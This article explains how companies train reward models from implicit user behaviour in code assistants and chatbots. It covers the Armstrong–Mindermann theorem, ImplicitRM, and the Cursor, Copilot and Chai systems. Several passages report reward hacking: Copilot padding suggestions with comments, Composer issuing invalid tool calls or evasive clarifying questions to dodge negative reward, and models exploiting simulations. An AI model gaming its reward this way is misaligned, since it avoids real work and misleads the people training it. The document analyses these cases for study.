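More data might separate these three explanations, but only if the company makes assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such assumptions no amount of observation can reveal what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π*. Even if the observer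 knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, any pair for which *p*(*R*) = *π* fits the evidence perfectly.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is one line, since a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward. So a person who never opens an assistant might value it enormously but have a planner that never opens assistants.

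The natural reply is that such explanations are far-fetched and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Applied to someone who doesn't use an assistant, these are:

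- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, so every action is a perfect choice.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and chooses the actions least likely to achieve it.

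A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. The result also depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

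A poker game illustrates the problem. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls, which means they will compare hands and the winner will take the money. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he will. She could therefore call whether she wants to win or to lose.

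People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions not learned from observation. Noisy rationality is one, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because human mistakes are often systematic. Other researchers have assumed a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated its strength along with the person's preferences. Another approach starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit systematic mistakes.

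Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help too. If an observer could see that Alice had calculated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, money would be the obvious motive. But the observer would still have to assume they had understood her reasoning correctly.

A company that wants to learn from non-use might reasonably assume that people who have tried a tool for a month on their own work decide whether to keep it roughly in their own interest. This excludes people who never noticed the tool or never got past setting it up. The assumption can still fail, because some people keep using things they would rather give up. The theorem also applies to asking people what they want, because an answer is behaviour too, and the company has to assume that it is sincere and well informed.

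### Missing actions as unlabelled data

Developers who train a reward model on behaviour have to build such assumptions into the training procedure. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ImplicitRM, that does this for actions such as copying a chatbot's answer. (This is a different team from the Wang, Shi and colleagues who studied AI summaries.)

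Copying is evidence of a good response, but a response that isn't copied should be treated as unlabelled, because a person may read a helpful answer and have no reason to copy it. Labelling copied responses 1 and all others 0 is simple, but it counts those helpful answers as bad. Chai's reward model similarly gave a 0 to responses that users didn't answer.

Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples usually assume that every unlabelled example is equally likely to be a hidden positive. Wang and colleagues object that some responses prompt action more readily than others. People often copy a good answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy a reply in a casual chat, even when they like it. An uncopied chat reply is therefore more likely to be a hidden positive than an uncopied factual answer.

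ImplicitRM represents a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*

*Y*\* is 1 if the user liked the response, *T* is 1 if the user was disposed to act, and *Y* is 1 if the user copied the response. *Y*\* and *T* divide users into four groups, and only those who both liked the response and were disposed to act copy it.

| Group | Liked the response? | Disposed to act? | Recorded |
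|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

Two small neural networks, which both take their input from the same language model, make the estimates. One estimates *p*, the probability that the user liked the response, and the other estimates *t*, the probability that the user was disposed to act. If the user copied the response, the method assumes that they liked it. If they didn't, the probability that they liked it anyway is:

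*w* = *p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

Suppose *p* is 0.7 for both a factual answer and a chat reply, but *t* is 0.8 for the answer and 0.1 for the reply. If the user copies neither, *w* is 32% for the answer and 68% for the reply. The simple approach would label both as failures.

At each training step, the networks estimate *p* and *t* for a batch of responses, and the program calculates *w* for those that nobody copied. It treats each uncopied response as a success with weight *w* and a failure with weight 1 − *w*, and adjusts the preference network to fit. The network for *t* learns in the same way from the estimated chance that the user was disposed to act. After training, the preference network is used as the reward model.

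Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew what every user liked. Users copy a share *pt* of responses, which counts fully as successes. The remaining 1 − *pt* counts with weight *w* and contributes *p*(1 − *t*), so the total is *pt* + *p*(1 − *t*) = *p*.

The proof relies on three strong assumptions. A copy must always mean that the user liked the response, which rules out accidental copies and copying a bad answer to complain about it. For a given prompt and response, whether the user likes the response must be independent of their disposition to act. The weights must also already be correct, although they depend on the values of *p* and *t* that the networks are still learning.

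The data may not be able to correct those values. In the factual answer example, suppose the true *p* is 0.7 and the true *t* is 0.8, so users copy the answer 56% of the time. If the networks instead estimate *p* at 0.8 and *t* at 0.7, they still predict 56%. The weight *w* becomes 55% and the average training label is 0.8, the same as the mistaken *p*, so training doesn't correct it. The copying rate depends only on the product of *p* and *t*, so only patterns across many responses or the design of the networks can separate them. This is a small instance of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

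ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in experiments on three public datasets of rated responses. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explained.

| Dataset | Every missing action counted as a failure | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
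| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods also achieved most of ImplicitRM's improvement over the simple approach, and some had lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Both parts of the method still contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when Wang and colleagues had it assume that all satisfied users acted, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning how the tendency to act varied. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simple approach was largest when actions were rare. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users acted on a tenth of the responses they liked and 0.10 when they acted on nine tenths.

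Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two chatbots, then had another AI model judge how safely the chatbots answered harmful requests. The larger chatbot's safety score on HarmBench was 0.93 with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the simple approach. These tests measure whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether it became more useful.

Wang and colleagues simulated user actions, such as copying a response, instead of observing real users. They divided explicit ratings into good and bad, then made the chance of an action depend on whether the response was good, not on whether it answered a factual question or continued a chat. The difference between factual answers and casual chat motivated their method, but these experiments don't show how well it would handle that difference.

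## How are ignored suggestions used to train coding assistants?

Companies that make coding assistants use ignored suggestions to train both the models that write suggestions and the filters that hide those a programmer would probably ignore. ImplicitRM treats a missing action as unlabelled, but most companies count an ignored suggestion as a rejection. That label is often wrong about the code, since a programmer may ignore a good suggestion while busy with something else. This error matters less for a filter, because a suggestion that appears at a bad moment distracts the programmer even if the code is good.

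### Filters that predict acceptance

By 2022, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had a filter that blocked some requests for suggestions. Parth Thakkar found it by reverse-engineering the part of Copilot that runs inside the editor, and described it in *copilot internals*, published under the username thakkarparth007. Before requesting a suggestion, Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raised the score and a closing bracket lowered it, which makes sense because code that ends in a closing bracket is often complete. If the score was below 15%, Copilot sent no request and the programmer saw no suggestion.

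The code did not show what GitHub had trained the filter to predict. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from the company behind the rival code editor Cursor, Jain (2025) guesses that it was the chance that a user would accept a suggestion.

A 15% cut-off makes sense only if showing a suggestion has a cost. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, measure that cost in time. Suppose a programmer needs *v* seconds to read a suggestion, *w* seconds to write the code by hand and *e* seconds to correct the suggestion after accepting it, and accepts it with probability *p*. Without the suggestion, the code takes *w* seconds. With it, the expected time is *v* + *pe* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time only if:

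*p* > *v* / (*w* − *e*)

If a programmer needs 3 seconds to read a suggestion, 20 to write the code without it and 5 to correct it after accepting, the suggestion is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is above 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. Time spent waiting for the suggestion is added to the reading time, *v*.

Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well enough to use the rule directly. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of the variation. Instead, they predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, using two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft who were writing Python. Copilot had shown them 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about a fifth. A suggestion counted as rejected if the programmer kept typing.

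Their filter decides in two stages whether to show a suggestion. The first model uses the code and the programmer's recent actions, and if it is confident enough, it makes the decision before Copilot generates anything. Otherwise, Copilot generates a suggestion, and a second model uses that as well to decide. On logs not used to train the models, the filter could hide 25.3% of suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. Copilot would not have needed to generate 12.9% of the suggestions. With a looser setting that always generated the suggestion first, the filter could hide 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

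Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the looser setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect is an overestimate. Their figures imply about 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 of the accepted ones, leaving 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions. The acceptance rate would have risen by more than two thirds, but programmers would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

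Logs don't record much of what determines whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about something else. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of the acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%.

A rejected suggestion can also be useful. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, give the example of a suggestion that reminds a programmer of the right function but gets its arguments wrong. Their assistant let people request a suggestion by pressing a key. When they trained their filter, they counted every request as a moment when the programmer wanted a suggestion, even if the programmer rejected the result. This keeps a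 badly written suggestion from being mistaken for a badly timed one, but it doesn't help with suggestions that appeared automatically.

### Higher acceptance, less accepted code

A filter can raise the acceptance rate just by hiding suggestions, so the rate alone doesn't show that programmers are getting more help. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) ran A/B tests of filters at JetBrains, which makes code editors. They also measured the share of characters in people's code that came from suggestions.

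In three tests, each covering one programming language, a filter that inspected finished suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33–48%. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10–14%, but with only 62 to 151 programmers in each group, none of these drops was statistically significant. A larger test, with about 1,750 programmers in each group, added a model that decided whether to request a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from suggestions fell by 2.4%, a statistically significant drop. Programmers also cancelled suggestions less often. They got slightly less code from the assistant and were interrupted slightly less. Whether they were better off overall depends on how disruptive the interruptions were, which these figures don't measure.

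The larger test also showed a weakness in predictions made from old logs. JetBrains chose a setting that blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per programmer fell by only 13.8%. The researchers attribute this to people changing how they worked once the filter was on, which created more occasions for a suggestion.

Filters also make it harder to train new filters, because nobody can find out whether the programmer would have accepted a hidden suggestion. JetBrains therefore switches its filters off to collect training data for new ones. The product is much worse without the filter that inspects finished suggestions, so the company has far less data for training that one.

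Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report a much bigger gain. Their filter used signs of activity, such as typing speed and recent acceptances, but not the code itself. Thirty seconds of inactivity counted as a rejection. After they added the filter to an assistant at their research centre, it blocked 35% of requests, and acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

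Filtering out bad suggestions can't explain that whole rise. Even if every request the filter blocked would have led to a rejection, the acceptance rate would have reached only 18.4/0.649, or 28.4%. The number of accepted suggestions also rose from 427 to 486, on slightly fewer requests, so something else must have changed. The study compared two periods rather than random groups, and only nine people used the assistant regularly. They may have become better at using it, moved on to easier tasks, or become more willing to read suggestions once fewer appeared.

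### Training the model to show nothing

Cursor chose not to add a filter. In September 2025 it described how it trains Tab, the model that writes its suggestions, to show nothing when the programmer probably wouldn't accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of examples. Jain explains the method with a simplified reward:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tab shows a suggestion and the programmer accepts it | 0.75 |
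| Tab shows a suggestion and the programmer doesn't accept it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing nothing always earns 0, so showing the suggestion is better exactly when *p* is above 25%. The same approach works for any threshold *t*. If an accepted suggestion earns 1 − *t* and an unaccepted one earns −*t*, the expected reward is:

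(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. With a gain of *G* for acceptance and a loss of *L* otherwise, it is *L*/(*G* + *L*), so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%.

Under Mozannar and colleagues' rule, 25% is the right threshold if reading a suggestion takes a quarter of the time that accepting it saves. That ratio probably differs between a single word and a ten-line function. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size, but the company has not published the formula.

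A reward from Meta gives an idea of how size can enter. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, studied suggestions for ordinary typing, such as text messages. For a suggestion of *n* characters, their reward is (1 − *α*)*n* − *β* if the user accepts it, −*αn* − *β* if the user ignores it, and 0 if the system shows nothing. Here *α* is the cost of reading each character and *β* is the cost of glancing at the suggestion, both as fractions of the time it takes to type a character. The expected reward is positive when:

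*p* > *α* + *β*/*n*

With the default values of about 0.08 and 0.12, a one-character suggestion needs a 19% chance of acceptance and a ten-character one only 9%. But reinforcement learning with this reward did not make typing faster than a fixed threshold did, at least for a simulated user who never made typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion. A fixed threshold may therefore be hard to beat when typing speed is the only goal.

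### How the training works

Cursor can't simply calculate *p* − 0.25 for each suggestion, because it doesn't know *p*. It uses a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model's choices are partly random, so in similar situations it sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training then makes choices that led to a positive reward more likely and choices that led to a negative reward less likely. The formula is:

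∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)]

*J* is the average reward, and *θ* is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that follows. ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over situations and actions.

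Suppose a model has a single parameter, *q*, which is the chance that it shows a suggestion in a certain kind of situation. Let *q* be 0.5, and let *p*, the chance that a programmer would accept the suggestion, be 0.4. In 100 such situations, the model shows 50 suggestions, and programmers accept 20 of them. For a shown suggestion, the slope of log *q* is 1/*q*, or 2. Each acceptance therefore contributes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, each of the other 30 suggestions contributes 2 × −0.25 = −0.5, and showing nothing contributes 0. The total is 30 − 15 = 15, or 0.15 per situation, which equals *p* − 0.25. Because the result is positive, training raises *q*, even though the model is never given the value of *p*.

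This works only with data from the current version of the model. Suppose training raises *q* to 0.8 and Cursor reuses the same 100 records. The slope is now 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the same calculation gives 0.09 instead of 0.15, even though programmers' preferences haven't changed. The old records contain too few shown suggestions for a model that now shows them 80% of the time. With one parameter, only the size of the step is wrong, but a real model has many parameters, and stale data can push some of them in the wrong direction.

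Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. But if *q* falls to zero in some situations, even fresh data contain no evidence about them. JetBrains can recover the missing evidence by switching off a separate filter, but Tab has no such filter.

### Fewer interruptions, about the same number of acceptances

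The trained version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer suggestions that people didn't accept.

Suppose Tab previously showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new version would show 79, and they would accept about 30. The number they didn't accept would fall from 70 to 49. Under the simplified reward, the total is the number of accepted suggestions minus a quarter of the number shown, so it would roughly double, from 5 to about 10.6, even though the assistant would help about as often as before.

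GitHub reports similar results for a Copilot feature called next edit suggestions, which predicts the next change a programmer will make to existing code. The table compares each 2025 release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the changes in the first two, again assuming they are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by the user | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
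|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | Not published | +1% |

Of the three Copilot releases, November's has the largest rise in acceptance rate and the only fall in the number of accepted suggestions. It may still be an improvement, because programmers had complained before the May release that the feature made too many suggestions. A drop in the number of suggestions they actively hid is better evidence that the suggestions bothered them less than a drop in the number they ignored is. The figures do not include the length or quality of the accepted edits.

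To train this feature, GitHub had a large language model grade proposed edits, and it added examples in which the right action was to suggest nothing. It did not train the feature directly on whether programmers accepted suggestions, but it used acceptance and hiding to choose between finished versions. It is exploring a version that would adapt to each programmer based on which suggestions they accept, dismiss or ignore.

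### Counting the code that people keep

Training a model to maximize acceptance can also make its suggestions shorter. The first line of a ten-line suggestion is more likely to be right than all ten lines, so a model can get more acceptances by offering one line at a time.

Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion, then gave it 164 short Python problems with known solutions. The model scored every opening portion of each correct solution, from the first token (a word or part of one) to the full solution. The full solution was the best choice, since the shorter portions were correct but incomplete. When the model was given only a description of the problem, its scores did not clearly favour any length. When it was also given the first few lines of the solution, the highest-scoring continuation was in the shortest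 fifth for over 60 of the problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. Part of the bias may come from the training data, if Copilot had mostly shown short suggestions.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and leave in their code. A new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

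Acceptance rate and the amount of suggested code that programmers keep can rank assistants differently. In an invented example, programmers accept 40 of one assistant's 100 suggestions, each 10 characters long, and keep all 400 characters. They accept only 25 of another assistant's 100 suggestions, but these average 40 characters, and they keep three quarters of the text, or 750 characters. The second assistant contributes nearly twice as much code despite its lower acceptance rate.

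Copilot was already checking whether people kept its code in 2022. Thakkar found that it looked for each accepted suggestion after 15 and 30 seconds, then after 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and counted it as still present if less than half of its words had changed. Ten minutes is long enough to detect when a programmer accepts a suggestion to read it properly and then deletes it, but too short to catch most bugs.

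In an early round of reinforcement learning, Copilot's model over-optimized for length, a form of reward hacking, and filled its suggestions with comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments. Counting the characters that programmers kept would not reliably have exposed the problem, because a programmer may accept useful code with unnecessary comments and never delete the comments.

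*Windsurf Tab v2* (2026), from Cognition, which now owns the code editor Windsurf, argues that an acceptance rate can be too high. A model could score well by making only one very obvious suggestion an hour. Cognition therefore kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the amount of code that people accepted. It reports an average gain of 54% in characters per prediction. In early training runs, the model wrongly tried to "repair" functions that a programmer had only just started typing, because the reward favoured code that could run.

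In interviews, some of Cognition's customers called a model too aggressive, while others called the same model too timid. Windsurf now lets people choose how aggressive its suggestions are. In the simplified Cursor reward, this amounts to letting each person choose *t*, which a company would otherwise have to guess from the suggestions people ignore.

### Training an agent on its users' reactions

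Cursor later extended its approach to Composer, a model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code to complete a task that a programmer describes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse, and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

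The argument for training on real sessions is that people are harder to simulate than computers. A company can build a convincing copy of a programmer's machine, but a simulated programmer may react differently from a real one. Models can also sometimes tell that they are in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, recalls that models tried tricks in simulated environments that they did not use in the real product.

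Cursor tested the results in A/B experiments on Composer 1.5. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are small improvements, and Cursor did not publish the number of users or the margins of error.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, explains how Cursor measures such reactions when it compares versions of its agent. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed periods. A language model also reads what the user writes next. Pasting in an error message counts as dissatisfaction, and moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success. Moving on is more informative than closing the program, because the person is still working and could have complained. However, they might have given up on the first feature or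 decided to fix it by hand, though fixing it by hand should lower the Keep Rate.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Training on real users produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands that Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

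In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so code it didn't write could not lower the reward. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

Both hacks arose because doing nothing carried no penalty. In the policy gradient formula, a discarded example contributes nothing to the update, just like an example with a reward of 0. Broken calls could still spread without being rewarded. When ordinary attempts at a hard task keep failing, training makes them less likely, and since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, unpunished actions, such as broken calls, become more likely.

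The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose an edit earns *G* if the user keeps it and −*L* if they don't, and a question earns 0. A model that maximizes reward will ask a question whenever the chance that the user would keep its edit is below *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 1, it will avoid every task on which it has less than an even chance of success.

Tab is meant to show nothing in such cases, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug is waiting for a result, so doing nothing is a failure. A fixed penalty *c* for each question would lower the threshold to (*L* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). With *c* at 0.6, Composer would ask only when its chance of success was below 20%. If *c* were 1 or more, it would never ask, even when the request was too vague to act on. A better reward would distinguish necessary questions from evasive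 ones, but a record of edits alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training in a live product gives a model more opportunities to exploit mistakes in the reward, but they argue that this cheating is harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will react badly, so each attempt helps reveal the mistake being exploited.

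This argument holds for tricks that work only in a simulation, such as those Cassano described. It is less convincing for Composer's two hacks, because it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases the reward didn't. People whose agent kept issuing broken commands were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded their annoyance. People who received an unnecessary question may have just answered it. Cursor discovered the second hack by tracking how often Composer edited code, which a company could also track in a simulation.

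Users also can't react to problems they haven't noticed. Cursor says Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit looks right and passes the available tests but causes a fault a month later, the user will probably have kept it, and training will have rewarded it. Real users therefore make reward hacking harder to sustain when it annoys them quickly and the company records their annoyance, but they offer much less protection against code that only looks good.

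Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a person returns, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the person would be evaluating a finished result. But it is hard to tell which of the agent's decisions made that result good or bad. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said that one session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single reward at the end is a poor guide to where something went wrong. It therefore added written feedback on specific faults, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation.

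## How are ended conversations used to train chatbots?

Makers of companion chatbots have trained models to predict whether a user will write again, because these chatbots produce only conversation, whereas a coding agent produces edits that a company can check an hour later. Chai published its method in 2023, and Meta described a larger system for its social apps in March 2026. The two companies reached different conclusions about how far to trust these predictions as a reward.

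### Labelling a response by what came after it

Chai Research could not find one metric that measured how engaging a response is, so it settled on three signs of a bad response: the conversation ends, the user presses a button to get a different response (a retry), or the user edits what the chatbot wrote. At the time, Chai's chatbots sent over 70 million responses a day. Users retried about 20% of them and edited 3%, but rated only 1%. Conversations averaged about 11 responses, which gave the company roughly 6 million endings a day to learn from.

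To turn endings into labels, Chai picks a number *K*. A response counts as good if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it, and bad otherwise. In a conversation with *N* responses, the label *y* of response number *i* is:

*y* = 1 if *i* ≤ *N* − *K*, and *y* = 0 if *i* > *N* − *K*

The last *K* responses before the user leaves count as bad, and all earlier ones count as good. Irvine and colleagues tried *K* values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 worked better than 1 and higher values didn't help.

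In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot playing a mentor for help apologizing to a friend. The chatbot sends six responses.

| Response | What the chatbot does | Messages the user sends afterwards | Label with *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what is wrong | 5 | Good |
| 2 | Asks what happened | 4 | Good |
| 3 | Lectures the user about friendship | 3 | Good |
| 4 | Drafts an apology that is far too formal | 2 | Good |
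| 5 | Drafts a warmer one but gets the friend's name wrong | 1 | Bad |
| 6 | Corrects the name, and the user sends the apology | 0 | Bad |

The sixth response gets a bad label because it solved the problem, which ended the conversation. The user put up with the lecture and kept going, so the lecture gets a good label. None of the six labels would have changed if the sixth response had been useless and the user had given up.

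Some conversations end for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly that length. Unless those users later resumed the same conversation, the rule would mark the last two responses before the limit as bad. Conversations also became 3% shorter when Chai deliberately delayed every response by one second, and 6% shorter with a two-second delay.

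The rule also labels a larger share of responses bad in short conversations. With *K* at 2, it labels both responses in a two-response conversation bad, but 98 of the responses in a 100-response conversation good. A reward model can therefore lower its error by learning which kinds of conversation run long, without learning much about which responses are better. Chai applied the reward model through best-of-N selection, which reduces this problem because all the candidate responses follow the same conversation. A bonus for the type of conversation raises all their scores equally and doesn't change which one is selected.

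### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai's short A/B tests included both new and existing users. They usually ran for twelve hours, but continued longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions by then. In the thirty-day tests, new users kept the same underlying model throughout but could talk to different characters.

Average conversation length was awkward to measure because a few very long conversations can dominate it. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the platform had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages.

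The cut-off can lower the average length even when conversations get longer. Suppose three conversations have 10, 20 and 90 messages, an average of 40. If a better chatbot made each one 50% longer, they would have 15, 30 and 135 messages. The cut-off would exclude the third, and the average would fall to 22.5. The effect is much weaker with millions of mostly short conversations, but the published figures give little information about the heaviest users.

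Irvine and colleagues trained the reward model on between 62,000 and 24 million rows, each containing one response and the conversation leading up to it. Every tenfold increase in data added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. At 24 million rows the gain was about 50%, although about 14 of those points came from better settings, such as letting the reward model read more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. The larger benefit from data favours behavioural labels, because a busy product generates millions of them.

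Users' star ratings were less useful. Reward models trained to predict them lengthened conversations by 1.2% to 9.8%, depending on how many stars counted as good. Over 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which left few bad examples to learn from. The reward model trained to separate four stars from three did worst.

The most informative experiment compared three labels over thirty days. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the response without a retry, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

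| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label based on endings produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a company choosing among these three by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. Chai normally ran the thirty-day test only on versions that had beaten the previous best on length, and the no-retry model might well have failed to qualify.

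The retention figures have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points. Using endings alone clearly improved retention. But adding them to the no-retry label raised the gain by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance, so most of the improvement may have come from retries. A retry is a much clearer complaint than a departure, since the user has read the response and asked for another one.

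Irvine and colleagues report that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of over 30% in retention, but the two figures come from different set-ups. The 70% comes from a series of short tests in which Chai tuned the reward model's settings and the number of candidate responses. For example, choosing from 16 candidates made conversations 13.6% longer than choosing from four, but it used four times as much computing and slowed the replies. The reward model that raised retention by over 30% lengthened conversations by 16.8%.

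### From choosing responses to changing the chatbot

Waiting thirty days for each result was too slow for Chai. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, explains that the company began showing each new model to 5,000 users and asking them to rate it. This cut the wait to about three hours and let a team of around five researchers test 20 to 50 models a day. Chai had trained on user behaviour because ratings were scarce, but it returned to ratings when it needed to choose between models quickly.

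Chai AI has also moved beyond best-of-N selection. The company claimed in a June press release that its latest model had achieved a 4% increase in Day-30 retention using GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm (Chai AI, 2026). The release doesn't give the number of users, the model used for comparison or the definition of the reward.

A gain this small could be due to chance if the test had too few users. Suppose 10% of new users are normally still active on day 30. If the 4% is a relative increase, it would raise that to 10.4%. With 10,000 users in each group, the minimum in Chai's 2023 tests, two identical chatbots would differ by at least 0.4 percentage points about a third of the time. Chai now has far more traffic and may have used much larger groups.

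A wrong reward can also do more harm with reinforcement learning. Suppose a chatbot writes one kind of reply once in every hundred attempts, and the reward model wrongly gives it a very high score. If the reward model is only used to pick from four candidates, users would see that kind of reply at most 4% of the time. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, and can make that kind of reply its usual one.

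### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It calls the process CharacterFlywheel. Meta started from its own Llama 3.1 and produced 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025. It began releasing them to the public in July 2024.

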